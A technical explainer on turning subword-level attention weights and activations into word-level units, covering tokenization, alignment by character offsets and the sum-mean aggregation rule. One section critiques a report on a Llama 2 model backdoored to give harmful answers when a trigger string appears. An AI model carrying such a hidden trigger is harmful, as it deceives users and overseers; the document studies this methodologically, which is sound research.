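# Aggregating subword attention and activations into word-level units

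## Word pieces, attention weights and hidden states

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into whole words or parts of words, which the research literature mostly calls "tokens" or "subwords". The model then computes attention weights between pairs of these pieces and activation vectors for individual pieces. Questions about syntax and meaning mostly concern words, so a researcher who wants to know whether a model links a verb to its object, or where it stores the verb's tense, has to convert piece-level numbers into word-level numbers.

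The conversion is trivial for a word that is a single piece, but there are several ways to do it for a split word, one that the tokenizer divides into two or more pieces. Suppose the tokenizer cuts "lower" in the sentence "Aim lower now" into "low" and "er". Suppose also that one part of the model, while processing "now", puts a weight of 0.35 on "aim", 0.30 on "low", 0.15 on "er" and 0.20 on "now" itself (the numbers are invented). Adding the weights of the two pieces gives "lower" 0.45, averaging them gives 0.225, keeping only the first gives 0.30, and keeping only the last gives 0.15. "Lower" has the most weight of any word if the analyst adds, but "aim" has the most under the other three rules, even though the model's own weights are the same in every case.

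### Why tokenizers split words

A model's fixed vocabulary cannot include every word, because languages keep producing new ones. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) addressed this problem in translation systems, whose vocabularies were typically limited to 30,000 to 50,000 words. These systems had no good way to handle other words, such as names, loanwords and German compounds like the one for "sewage water treatment plant". A vocabulary of single characters or bytes would cover every word, but it makes the text much longer. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle, 2026) gives a ratio of around four bytes per subword piece. Attention compares every position with every other, so a text four times as long needs sixteen times as many comparisons. Subword vocabularies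 are a compromise that keeps common strings whole and splits rare ones into pieces.

Byte-pair encoding, which Sennrich and his co-authors adapted from data compression, builds a subword vocabulary by merging symbols. It starts with each word as a sequence of characters plus an end-of-word mark. It then repeatedly finds the most frequent pair of adjacent symbols and merges that pair into a new symbol wherever it occurs. Merges never cross a word boundary. The only setting is the number of merges, and the size of the final vocabulary is the size of the initial character vocabulary plus that number.

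Their own toy case has a dictionary of four words: "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". These contain ten different letters, which with the end mark (written · here) make eleven symbols. Four merges follow:

- r and · become r·
- l and o become lo
- lo and w become low
- e and r· become er·

Each of these pairs occurs in two of the four words. The word "lower" is not in the dictionary, but the tokenizer can still encode it. It splits the word into characters, applies the merges in order, and produces "low" and "er·".

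The algorithm chooses these pieces from counts alone, even when the result looks like a grammatical split into stem and ending. Sennrich and colleagues also print a dictionary in which "low" occurs five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. When the algorithm runs on those counts, eight merges make "newest" a single piece, while "lower" is still split into "low", "e", "r" and the end mark. The same word can thus be split into different pieces, and a different number of them, depending on the text the tokenizer learned from.

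Byte-pair encoding is still the de facto standard for large language models, according to Gigant and colleagues. The main alternative, Unigram, assigns probabilities to pieces and looks for the most probable way to divide a text. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers* (2026) describes Unigram's pieces as following word structure more closely. It also describes WordPiece, an older Google method that likewise keeps frequent words whole and breaks up rare ones. Some models work directly on bytes, but analysts still have to combine units, since "lower" then consists of five bytes.

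### What an attention head computes

Nearly all current language models descend from the Transformer, an architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A Transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer contains several attention heads, small components that move information between positions in the text. The base version of BERT, a Google model from 2018, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 in all.

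A head receives one vector for each piece. It multiplies the vector of piece $i$ by three learned matrices and obtains a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The weight that piece $i$ places on piece $j$ is then

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j .$$

The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ measures how well the query and key match. Dividing it by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors, keeps the scores from growing too large. The softmax function then exponentiates each score, which makes it positive, and divides by the sum of the exponentials so that the weights add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output $o_i$ is the average of the value vectors under these weights.

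Written out for all pairs of pieces, the weights form the head's attention matrix. For "Aim lower now" it might look like this, with the opening example as its last row:

| attending piece | aim | low | er | now | row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aim | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| low | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| er | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| now | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
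| column total | 1.05 | 1.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 4.00 |

Each row of the matrix holds the weights that one piece assigns. The softmax makes every row sum to 1, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats each row as a probability vector. Each column holds the weights that one piece receives, and column totals can differ: here "low" receives 1.50 and "now" only 0.50. Together, the column totals add up to the number of pieces. The matrix also need not be symmetric. For example, "er" places 0.60 on "low", while "low" places 0.40 on "er".

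The word "lower" occupies two rows and two columns of this table, and combining the rows is a different problem from combining the columns. In the row for "now", the entries in the two "lower" columns are parts of a single total of 1, while the two "lower" rows are separate distributions that each sum to 1.

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, interpret an attention weight as the importance of one piece in producing the next representation of another. The formula supports this reading, but the output also depends on the value vectors. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, point out that weights alone leave out the magnitude of the vectors they multiply. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 10 contributes as much as a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 2. No rule for combining pieces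 into words fixes this, because the resulting word-level matrix still contains only weights.

### Hidden states, neurons and probes

A piece's hidden state is the vector that the model holds for it after a given layer. Interpretability researchers also call it the residual stream, because each layer adds its output to the existing vector instead of replacing it. Multilingual BERT, a version of BERT for about a hundred languages, has an embedding layer (a table with one starting vector per piece) followed by 12 more layers, and each hidden state has 768 numbers. If its tokenizer splits a word in two, an analyst who wants one vector for the word has two candidates at each of the 13 layers.

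Neuron activations come from the other main component of a layer, the feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. The block multiplies the incoming vector $x$ by a learned matrix and passes every resulting number through a nonlinear function $g$:

$$n = g(x W_{\text{in}}).$$

Each entry of $n$ is the activation of one neuron. In the original Transformer, $g$ replaces negative numbers with zero, so inputs of 1.3 and −0.7 give activations of 1.3 and 0. Suppose a neuron has activation 1.3 at "low" and 0 at "er". Its activation for "lower" is 1.3 if the analyst takes the maximum, 0.65 if they take the mean, and 0 if they take the last piece.

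Researchers often examine neurons one at a time. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives the usual reason, which is that the function $g$ acts on each coordinate separately, making a single neuron more likely to have a meaning of its own. A hidden state has no such preferred axes, so researchers mostly treat it as a whole vector.

Researchers train a probe to find out what such a vector contains. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines a probe as a classifier that maps a model's internal representations to some property, usually a linguistic one. For example, one could collect hidden states for many words, label each word with its part of speech, train a small classifier on some of them and test it on the rest. If the classifier does well, the hidden states contain information about the part of speech. Belinkov stresses that this does not show that the model uses that information,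 since the probe is trained after the model and plays no role in its predictions. The score also depends on the choice of classifier and on the labelled data.

When a word is split, the result also depends on how we get a single vector for the word. The label "adverb" belongs to "lower" as a whole, but the model produces one vector for "low" and another for "er", so some rule has to turn the two into one input. Any such rule is a form of pooling, whether it picks one piece, averages them or does something more elaborate.

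### Dependency relations

Much of the research on attention compares it with dependency parses. A dependency relation is a directed link between two words, in which the dependent modifies or completes the governor. In "They win the lottery", an example from the *Stanford typed dependencies manual* by de Marneffe and Manning (2008), "win" governs its direct object, "lottery". In "The man is here", "man" governs "the". In the basic form of the Stanford scheme, every word except the one at the top of the sentence has exactly one governor, and the relations form a tree. Linguists often call the governor the "head", a term unrelated to attention heads.

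Because each word has a single governor, Clark and colleagues could test an attention head simply by checking whether the other word on which it places the most weight is the governor. They also trained a probe that takes the weights of all heads as input and estimates, for every pair of words, how likely one is to govern the other. In both cases, the parse has one row and one column for "lower", but the model has two of each.

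Universal Dependencies, an annotation scheme used for more than a hundred languages, does not parse units smaller than words. In *Universal Dependencies*, de Marneffe, Manning and colleagues (2021) argue that words are built from their parts on different principles than sentences are built from words. Their argument concerns meaningful parts such as stems and endings. There is even less reason to include pieces derived from frequency counts in a parse, so the model's attention weights and hidden states have to be aggregated to the word level.

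### Causal and bidirectional models

In a bidirectional model, each piece can attend to pieces on both sides. The standard example is BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), which uses left and right context in every layer. In a causal model, such as those in the GPT family, each piece can attend only to itself and to earlier pieces. This restriction is necessary for text generation because the model has to predict each piece before it exists.

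The restriction enters the attention formula through a mask. Before the softmax, the model sets the score of every later position to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is 0, so those weights vanish and the remaining ones share the total of 1. With the scores behind the earlier table, the result would be as follows:

| attending piece | aim | low | er | now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aim | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
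| low | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| er | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0 |
| now | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Every weight above the diagonal is 0. "Aim" can attend only to itself, so it puts its full weight there regardless of what the sentence is about. "Er" can attend to "low", but the reverse is impossible, so the zero in that cell carries no information about how the model treats the word.

The same holds for hidden states. At the bottom of the model, the vector for "low" depends on the piece and its position. Each attention head then adds information from "aim" and "low" only, and the feed-forward block adds nothing from other positions. The next piece therefore cannot affect the hidden state at "low" at any layer, whether it turns "low" into "lower", "lowest" or something else. An analyst who represents a split word by its first piece is measuring a causal model before it has processed the whole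 word. The last piece is the earliest position where all of "lower" is available. In a bidirectional model, the whole word is available at both pieces from the first layer on, though the model may not use it.

The *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) warns that a word early in a sentence has less context available under a causal model, so a low score there does not by itself show that the model is less sensitive to context. Causal and bidirectional models are also hard to compare because they usually differ in size and training data. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) presents pairs of models that have the same configuration and differ only in attention direction and training task.

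### Three decisions

To apply any of these measurements to words, the analyst must first decide which pieces form a word. Tokenizers mark word boundaries in different ways. *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference* (Ács, Kádár and Kornai, 2021) compares multilingual BERT, which puts "##" in front of every piece that continues a word, with a model that marks the beginnings of words instead. The words in a parse may also differ from the strings between spaces. For example, Universal Dependencies treats the "'s" in "the army's" as a separate word.

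A word split into several pieces has several rows and columns in the attention matrix, and the analyst must choose how to combine them into one row and one column. Clark and colleagues sum the attention weights to a split word's pieces and average the weights from them. We call this the sum-mean rule.

Hidden states and neuron activations need a pooling rule. Ács and colleagues list the first piece, the last piece, the sum, the mean and the maximum among the options, along with small networks that learn how to combine the pieces. Choosing a rule in the abstract is hard because the model may already have combined some of the pieces' information, so one piece's vector can represent much more than that piece.

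## Matching pieces to words

An analyst needs a list that assigns each piece to its word. The list is obvious for "Aim lower now", but over a whole corpus, tokenizers and parses often place word boundaries differently.

### Word indices and character offsets

Many researchers load models through Transformers, a Python library that the company Hugging Face maintains. Its tokenizers can return two things for each piece. One is the index of the word that the piece came from, through the function `word_ids()`. The other is the piece's character offsets, the positions in the original text where it starts and ends. A course page, Hugging Face's *Fast tokenizers’ special powers*, shows both for the sentence "My name is Sylvain and I work at Hugging Face in Brooklyn." BERT's tokenizer cuts "Sylvain" into four pieces:

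| piece | S | ##yl | ##va | ##in | and |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word index | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| start, end | 11, 12 | 12, 14 | 14, 16 | 16, 18 | 19, 22 |

Counting starts at 0, and the end offset is the position just after the last character. The tokenizer also adds a special piece at each end of the sentence. These pieces don't belong to any word, so their word index is `None` and both their offsets are 0.

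A "word" in this library is a unit that the pre-tokenizer produces, as a forum answer in *What is a "word"?* explains. The pre-tokenizer cuts the text into rough chunks before the subword algorithm runs, and no piece can span two chunks. In the sentence about Sylvain, the final full stop is a word with its own index. "I'll" is one word if the pre-tokenizer cuts only at spaces, and more than one if it also cuts at punctuation. The word index is nearly sufficient for many analyses of English, but the indices do not line up with the rows of a parse when a treebank (a corpus with a parse for each sentence) divides the text differently. Offsets are more general because an analyst can compare them with any other division of the same string.

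### The alignment procedure

The analyst also needs a character span for each treebank word. Universal Dependencies files store the text of each sentence and mark the words that have no space after them, which is enough to work out the spans. The rest is a search for overlaps:

```
for each piece p:
    if p is a special piece:
        word(p) = none
        continue
    (a, b) = character span of p, minus spaces at its ends
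    if a == b:
        if p is only a space marker: word(p) = none
        else: stop, the offsets are faulty
    else:
        hits = all words (c, d) with a < d and c < b
        if there is exactly one hit: word(p) = that word
        else: report p

for each word w:
    if no piece has word(p) = w: report w
```

In "Aim lower now" the words cover characters 0–3, 4–9 and 10–13. A tokenizer that keeps spaces inside its pieces returns 3–7 for " low" and 7–9 for "er". Without its space, " low" covers 4–7. Both pieces overlap only "lower". A stricter test that requires each piece to lie inside its word fails on such tokenizers unless the analyst trims the spaces first. In *Qwen tokenizer, omit Ġ from offset_mapping*, a user who wanted plain text spans from a Qwen3 tokenizer encountered these extra spaces.

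Special pieces and pieces that consist only of a space belong to no word, and the analyst normally sets them aside. When a word has no pieces, it is usually because the tokenizer truncated the sentence at the model's maximum length. A piece that overlaps two words is harder to handle. This can happen even when the piece looks ordinary. For example, Universal Dependencies analyses the French "du" as two words, "de" and "le", that share one written form. No rule can divide that piece, so the analyst has to treat the two words as one unit or leave them out.

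### Failures of the library functions

Only the library's "fast" tokenizers, written in Rust, return word indices and offsets. Requesting offsets from a Python-based tokenizer raises an error, according to Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* reference page. A user of the French model Flaubert had the same problem with `word_ids()`, as described in *Issue with Flaubert Tokenizer as word_ids() method is not available for*.

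Several users have reported that Llama 3 tokenizers return wrong offsets without an error message or warning. In *Unexpected Results from Tokenizer*, justshao tokenized "Sample input" and got 0, 0 for "Sample" and 6, 6 for "input", so both pieces had empty spans. Code that recognises special pieces by their 0, 0 offsets would also discard "Sample", though the library can return a separate mask of special pieces, which avoids this. *BUGs on offset-mapping* has a longer example that begins with the word "Suppose". The tokenizer splits that word into two pieces with correct spans, but every later piece in the text has an empty one, so an analyst who inspected only the split words would have seen nothing wrong. Aflt98 reported the problem for Llama 3.1 in *tokenizer offset_mapping is incorrect*, and the chip maker Cerebras distributes a tokenizer class that replaces the faulty calculation.

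The available functions also depend on the version of the underlying tokenizers library. In release 0.22.2, each piece has an optional word index and offsets, according to the source code in Docs.rs' *tokenizers 0.22.2*. Hugging Face's *Encoding*, the reference page for the version 1.0 release candidates, lists both as not yet available. A pipeline built on the older release may need changes after an upgrade.

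A forum answer in *Transformers.js need for token to char mapping* warns against rebuilding missing offsets by decoding the pieces into text and matching that text with the original, because encoding the decoded text again does not always give the same pieces. Normalization, the clean-up that some tokenizers apply first, also discards information. For example, the uncased BERT tokenizer turns "Héllò hôw are ü?" into "hello how are u?", so a search for the decoded words in the original text would fail. Working offsets avoid this problem because the library tracks the alignment while it normalizes, according to Hugging Face's *Components*.

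### Boundary markers

Another fallback is to read word boundaries from the markers in the pieces themselves. One user in *Issues with offset_mapping values* did this after getting unusable offsets. Apart from the "##" of WordPiece, BERT's method, two conventions are common:

- SentencePiece, which T5 uses, replaces spaces with a start symbol, "▁", so the symbol normally appears on the first piece of a word.
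- Byte-level byte-pair encoding, as in GPT-2 and Llama 3, keeps the space as part of the following piece and displays it as "Ġ". In "Hello world", the piece "Ġworld" stands for the five letters and the space before them, as Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* explains.

Pre-tokenizers also differ in where they split text, which the markers do not fully show. The table lists the chunks that four pre-tokenizers produce, separated by slashes.

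| text | BERT | T5 | GPT-2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello, | Hello / , | ▁Hello, | Hello / , | Hello / , |
| are you? (two spaces) | are / you / ? | ▁are / ▁you? | Ġare / Ġ / Ġyou / ? | Ġare / Ġ / Ġyou / ? |
| I'll | I / ' / ll | ▁I'll | I / 'll | I / 'll |
| well-known | well / - / known | ▁well-known | well / - / known | well / -known |

The first two rows for BERT, T5 and GPT-2 come from Hugging Face's *Normalization and pre-tokenization*, and the others follow from the splitting rules. Llama 3's rule is a regular expression, reproduced in a comment in *llama.cpp-prismml / src /llama-vocab.cpp*. It lists English contraction endings such as "'ll" and "'t", and it matches a run of letters together with one preceding character that is not a letter, digit or line break, so the hyphen stays with "known".

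Under the rule that every GPT-2 piece without "Ġ" continues the previous word, the question mark becomes part of "you" because no space precedes it. The two spaces produce a lone "Ġ", which the rule counts as an extra word. T5 ignores the second space, but its start symbols don't separate the question mark from "you" either. With contractions, BERT's markers give too many words. None of the three pieces of "I'll" carries "##", so counting unmarked pieces gives three words where a Universal Dependencies treebank has two, "I" and "'ll". Markers can separate words at spaces, but an analyst who wants treebank words needs offsets or extra rules for punctuation.

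### Tokenizing each word alone

None of this matching is necessary if the analyst passes the treebank words to the tokenizer one at a time, because each piece then comes from a known word. Ács and colleagues did this when they compared pooling rules. They kept the word divisions of Universal Dependencies and ran the subword tokenizer on individual words instead of full sentences. The Transformers library supports this with the `is_split_into_words` option, which accepts a list of words as input.

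Tokenizing each word separately may produce different pieces from tokenizing the running text. English treebanks divide "don't" into "do" and "n't". BERT's tokenizer splits "don't" in running text into "don", an apostrophe and "t", but it splits the two treebank words into "do", "n", an apostrophe and "t". With GPT-2, a word tokenized alone has no space before it, so "world" becomes a different piece from "Ġworld", which includes the space, and has a different vector. A tokenizer option adds a space before each word, but it also adds one before commas and full stops, where ordinary text has none.

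*Tokenization Gotchas* describes the same effect in prompts for chat models. An opening bracket gets one token ID when a program encodes it separately from the preceding marker and another when the program joins the two strings first, so the model receives different input for the same text.

The effect is largest in scripts without spaces. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model with a SentencePiece-style tokenizer, puts its start symbol before every word that it receives separately. Ács and colleagues found that this symbol stood alone as a piece before 86.6% of Chinese and 92.9% of Japanese words, but only 0.8% of English ones. Running Chinese text has hardly any spaces for the symbol to replace, so most of these pieces appear only because the words were passed in separately. If an analyst then represents each word by its first piece, most Chinese words will be represented by a piece that contains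 none of their characters.

For these reasons, it is usually better to tokenize the running sentence and align the pieces to words afterwards. This keeps the input close to the text on which the model was trained, though some word boundaries will not match. If an analyst does use word lists, the library's offsets count from the start of each word rather than the start of the sentence. In *Bug with tokernizer's offset mapping for NER problems?*, a user mistook this behavior for a bug.

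### Two repairs for mismatched boundaries

The treebank splits "don't" into "do" and "n't", while GPT-2 splits it into "don" and "'t". The piece "don" therefore contains "do" and the first letter of "n't". Assigning it to "do", where most of its letters are, would keep both words but count part of the negation towards the auxiliary.

Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, instead merge neighbouring units where the treebank and the model disagree, until the two divisions are compatible. They sum the corresponding rows and columns of the attention matrix. Because a merged unit can contain several treebank words, they also adjust the parse so that every part of the unit after the first depends on the first. In "I don't know", the merged unit is "don't". Universal Dependencies attaches both "do" and "n't" to "know", but after the adjustment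 "n't" depends on "do", so the evaluation no longer tests the link between the negation and the verb. This matters little if such cases are rare, but a study of negation or auxiliaries would lose the words it is about. For such a study, it would be safer to leave out the merged units and report how many there were.

Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl (2025), in *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer*, needed a common unit for another purpose. They replace a trained model's tokenizer with a new one, and train the new pieces' starting vectors so that attention behaves as it did before. To compare the two versions they divide a text $s$ into segments $s_1, \dots, s_m$ such that, for every tokenizer $T$ involved,

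$$T(s_1) \circ T(s_2) \circ \dots \circ T(s_m) = T(s),$$

where $\circ$ joins sequences of pieces. They choose the shortest segments that meet the condition, so that no boundary cuts through a piece of either tokenizer.

Their algorithm finds the segments from character offsets. It takes the first piece from each tokenizer and opens a segment that runs to the later of the two ends. Any piece that starts before that end joins the segment, and extends it if the piece ends later. A new segment begins when the next piece from each tokenizer starts at or after the segment's end. In their example, the old tokenizer divides "formula" into "for", "m" and "ula", and the new one divides it into "form" and "ula". The first segment is therefore "form" and the second is "ula". The algorithm guarantees only that no segment boundary falls inside a piece. This is a little looser than the equation, since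 many tokenizers would add a start symbol to "ula" if they encoded it separately.

These segments can be shorter than words, which is fine for comparing tokenizers but not for comparing a model with a parse. Including the treebank's words as one more division of the text fixes this, because no boundary can then fall inside a word. "Formula" stays whole, and "don't" becomes a single segment, as it does under the merging rule. Including the tokenizers of several models gives all of them the same units. Adding tokenizers can only remove boundaries, though, and Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl note that in the worst case the whole text becomes one segment.

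### Scripts without spaces

Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not put spaces between words, so the library's word index does not reliably correspond to words in these languages. BERT-style splitting treats each Chinese character as a separate unit. OCaml's *package saga*, the documentation of a reimplementation, gives the example of the greeting 你好, which is split into two units. A tokenizer that cuts only at spaces, like T5's, keeps the greeting in one unit with all the text around it up to the nearest spaces. A Chinese sentence of ten characters would therefore count as ten words with the first kind of tokenizer and one word with the second.

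The analyst therefore has to take word boundaries from a treebank or a segmentation program, and these follow different standards. One standard might count 北京大学 (Peking University) as a single word, and another might divide it into "Beijing" and "university". If the tokenizer has a piece for each half, the same attention weight from "university" to "Beijing" is internal to a word under the first standard and a link between two words under the second. The analyst can count it as evidence about syntax only under the second standard. If the tokenizer has a single piece for the whole name, the second standard puts a word boundary inside that piece, and the analyst has to merge the two words.

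Such differences exist within single treebanks. Universal Dependencies distributes its Japanese GSD treebank in two versions, one with short word units and one with long ones. Spaces do not always mark word boundaries either. Vietnamese puts them between syllables, so a pre-tokenizer that splits at spaces counts the single word "học sinh" ("pupil") as two. Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl use minimal segments instead of words partly because word segmentation is ambiguous in some languages. That works for comparing two tokenizers, but studying the relation between a verb and its object still requires deciding where each begins and ends. A result for one of these languages is therefore reproducible only if the analyst names the segmentation standard as well as the model.

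## Converting a piece-level attention matrix to words

An analyst can use a list that assigns each piece to a word to reduce an attention matrix to one row and one column per word. BERT's tokenizer split about 8% of the words in Clark and colleagues' data. For these words, they use the sum-mean rule, which sums the attention going to a word's pieces and averages the attention coming from them. They note that the attention from each word still sums to 1.

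### The sum-mean rule as a matrix product

Let $A$ be the attention matrix of a text with $n$ pieces, where row $i$ holds the weights that piece $i$ gives out. Two more matrices record which pieces form which words. $S$ has a row for each piece and a column for each word, with a 1 where the piece belongs to the word and a 0 elsewhere. $M$ has a row for each word and a column for each piece. If word $u$ has $n_u$ pieces, row $u$ of $M$ contains $1/n_u$ at each of those pieces and 0 elsewhere. The word-level matrix is then

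$$W = M A S, \qquad W_{uv} = \frac{1}{n_u} \sum_{i \in u} \sum_{j \in v} A_{ij}.$$

Multiplying by $S$ on the right adds up columns, and multiplying by $M$ on the left averages rows. Either step can come first.

Suppose the tokenizer divides "the tokenizer works" into four pieces, and one attention head has these (invented) weights:

| attending piece | the | token | ##izer | works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
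| the | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| token | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| ##izer | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| works | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The two matrices for this sentence are

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Adding the two middle columns turns the row for "token" into 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 and the row for "##izer" into 0.10, 0.70, 0.20. The mean of these two is the row for "tokenizer":

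| attending word | the | tokenizer | works | row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| tokenizer | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| works | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

If we pick one of word $u$'s pieces at random, then pick an attended piece using the probabilities in the first piece's row, $W_{uv}$ is the probability that the attended piece belongs to word $v$.

To prove that the rows always sum to 1, write $\mathbf{1}$ for a column of ones of whatever length is needed. Multiplying a matrix by $\mathbf{1}$ gives its row totals. Every piece belongs to exactly one word, so $S\mathbf{1} = \mathbf{1}$. The softmax makes every row of $A$ sum to 1, so $A\mathbf{1} = \mathbf{1}$. Row $u$ of $M$ has $n_u$ entries of $1/n_u$, so $M\mathbf{1} = \mathbf{1}$. Therefore

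$$W\mathbf{1} = M A (S \mathbf{1}) = M (A \mathbf{1}) = M \mathbf{1} = \mathbf{1}.$$

The first step fails if some pieces don't belong to a word, such as the special pieces at the start and end of a sentence. The proof holds only if each of these pieces has its own row and column.

The sum-mean rule isn't the only one that keeps the row totals at 1. The proof works for any $M$ whose rows sum to 1, so the analyst could give a word's last piece more weight than its first, or all the weight. But among rules that use weighted sums, the columns have to be added without weights. If we multiply each column $j$ by some number $c_j$ before adding, a piece that puts all its attention on piece $j$ has a row total of $c_j$, so the total is 1 for every possible row only if every $c_j$ is 1.

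### A reversed statement of the rule

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a US intelligence research program about hidden backdoors in AI models. One chapter examines attention in a Llama 2 model trained to give harmful answers whenever the prompt contains the trigger "CalatheaOrnata". It reverses the rule by prescribing a sum for the attention from a split word and an average for the attention to it, and claims that the attention from each word still sums to 1.

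A different layout of the matrix could not rescue this claim, because "from" and "to" mean the same thing whichever way one writes the table. The layout is the usual one in any case. Reese and colleagues define rows as the attention that a piece gives out, and one of their equations sets each row total to 1. Their rule corresponds to $S^{\top} A M^{\top}$, where $\top$ swaps rows and columns. In the four-piece example it gives:

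| attending word | the | tokenizer | works | row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| tokenizer | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 1.35 |
| works | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.78 |

None of the rows sums to 1, so the claim is false. The error may be only in the wording, because when Reese and colleagues discuss their results, they describe summing the attention to a split word's pieces, which is the standard direction. Anyone reproducing the analysis would still need to know which version the code used. The trigger has seven pieces, so the attention from any single piece to the trigger is seven times larger under one version than under the other.

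### Origin in machine translation

The rule is at least two years older than the work on BERT. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) examined whether the attention in a translation system matches word alignment, that is, which input word each output word translates. They compared the attention weights with the output of fast-align, a conventional alignment program. Fast-align worked on whole words and the translation system on pieces, so they added the attention scores of an input word's pieces and averaged the attention vectors of an output word's pieces, as a footnote explains. This is the sum-mean rule, since output words attend to input words.

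In five of the six translation directions tested, the most-attended input word agreed with fast-align 72.5% to 78.0% of the time. From German to English, agreement was only 14.9%, and in the example shown, the attention is off by one position throughout.

*Understanding Neural Machine Translation by Simplification* (Tang, Sennrich and Nivre, 2019) uses the same rule for the same purpose and credits Koehn and Knowles. Clark and colleagues state the rule without a citation, as do Koehn and Knowles, who treat it as a technical detail. Someone else may well have used it before them. The rule has since spread to other fields, including the study of ancient Greek texts, where the BERT-based project *Logion* (2023) uses it to define which word another word "attends most to".

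In translation, the attending and attended words belong to different languages, so the matrix has no diagonal and no attention between pieces of the same word. These only became an issue when researchers applied the rule to models like BERT, in which a text attends to itself.

### Adding or averaging the attended pieces

In the example, the sum-mean rule gives "works" a weight of 0.44 on "tokenizer" and 0.36 on "the", so "works" attends most to "tokenizer" if we ignore its attention to itself. The weight on "tokenizer" drops to 0.22 if we instead average its two columns, take the larger weight, or keep only the first piece, and "works" then attends most to "the". A researcher testing whether this head links verbs to their subjects would count the sentence as a success under the sum-mean rule and as a failure under the other three.

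The case for adding the weights in a row is that they are shares of a single total. A head's output is a sum of weighted value vectors, one for each piece, so the contribution of "tokenizer" is the sum of the contributions of "token" and "##izer". Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl use this in their method for replacing a model's tokenizer. They add the weighted vectors over all pieces of a segment, and the segment totals sum exactly to the head's output. Adding only the weights is cruder because it ignores the value vectors. If the value vectors of "token" and "##izer" had the same length and pointed in opposite directions, and each piece had a weight of 0.22, their contributions to the output would cancel out, but the word-level matrix would still show 0.44.

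The main objection to summing is that it favors words split into several pieces. A head that spread its attention evenly over the four pieces would give each 0.25, so "tokenizer", which has two pieces, would get 0.50. Reese and colleagues see peaks in the attention to units merged from several pieces and attribute them to the summing. They nevertheless conclude that the harmful answer attends strongly to the trigger and depends on it. That conclusion seems premature, since a seven-piece trigger would produce a peak even if attention were spread evenly. Comparing the trigger with a harmless seven-piece string in the same place would have been a better test.

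The sum doesn't necessarily equal the weight that the word would have had as a single piece. Suppose "tokenizer" were one piece with the same score that "token" and "##izer" each have now. The exponentials of the scores in the row for "works" would then be in the proportions 0.36, 0.22 and 0.20, which add up to 0.78. The weight on "tokenizer" would be 0.22/0.78, or about 0.28, and "the" would have 0.46. For the single piece to keep a weight of 0.44, its exponential would have to be twice as large, which means a score higher by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and nothing in the model guarantees this.

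Averaging the columns and then rescaling the row to sum to 1 also gives 0.28. The sum measures how much of the head's attention went to the word, while the rescaled mean estimates how much would have gone there if the tokenizer had kept the word whole, assuming that the single piece had a typical score. The sum is the better default for describing what a model did with a particular text. But if a result disappears when we use the rescaled mean, it may be due more to the tokenizer than to the head.

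Readers can only check this if they know which rule a study used, and not every study makes it clear. *Attention on Multiword Expressions* (2025) treats each idiom or fixed phrase as a single unit. Its description of the preprocessing mentions aggregating the weights of all the pieces but doesn't specify a sum or a mean. For a phrase of five pieces, the attention received from any other piece would be five times as large with a sum as with a mean.

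### Six rules compared

The table shows the rows for "tokenizer" and "works" under the sum-mean rule and five alternatives. The three numbers in each row are the weights on "the", "tokenizer" and "works".

| rule | row for "tokenizer" | total | row for "works" | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sum-mean | 0.15, 0.65, 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.36, 0.44, 0.20 | 1.00 |
| sum-sum | 0.30, 1.30, 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.36, 0.44, 0.20 | 1.00 |
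| mean-mean | 0.15, 0.325, 0.20 | 0.675 | 0.36, 0.22, 0.20 | 0.78 |
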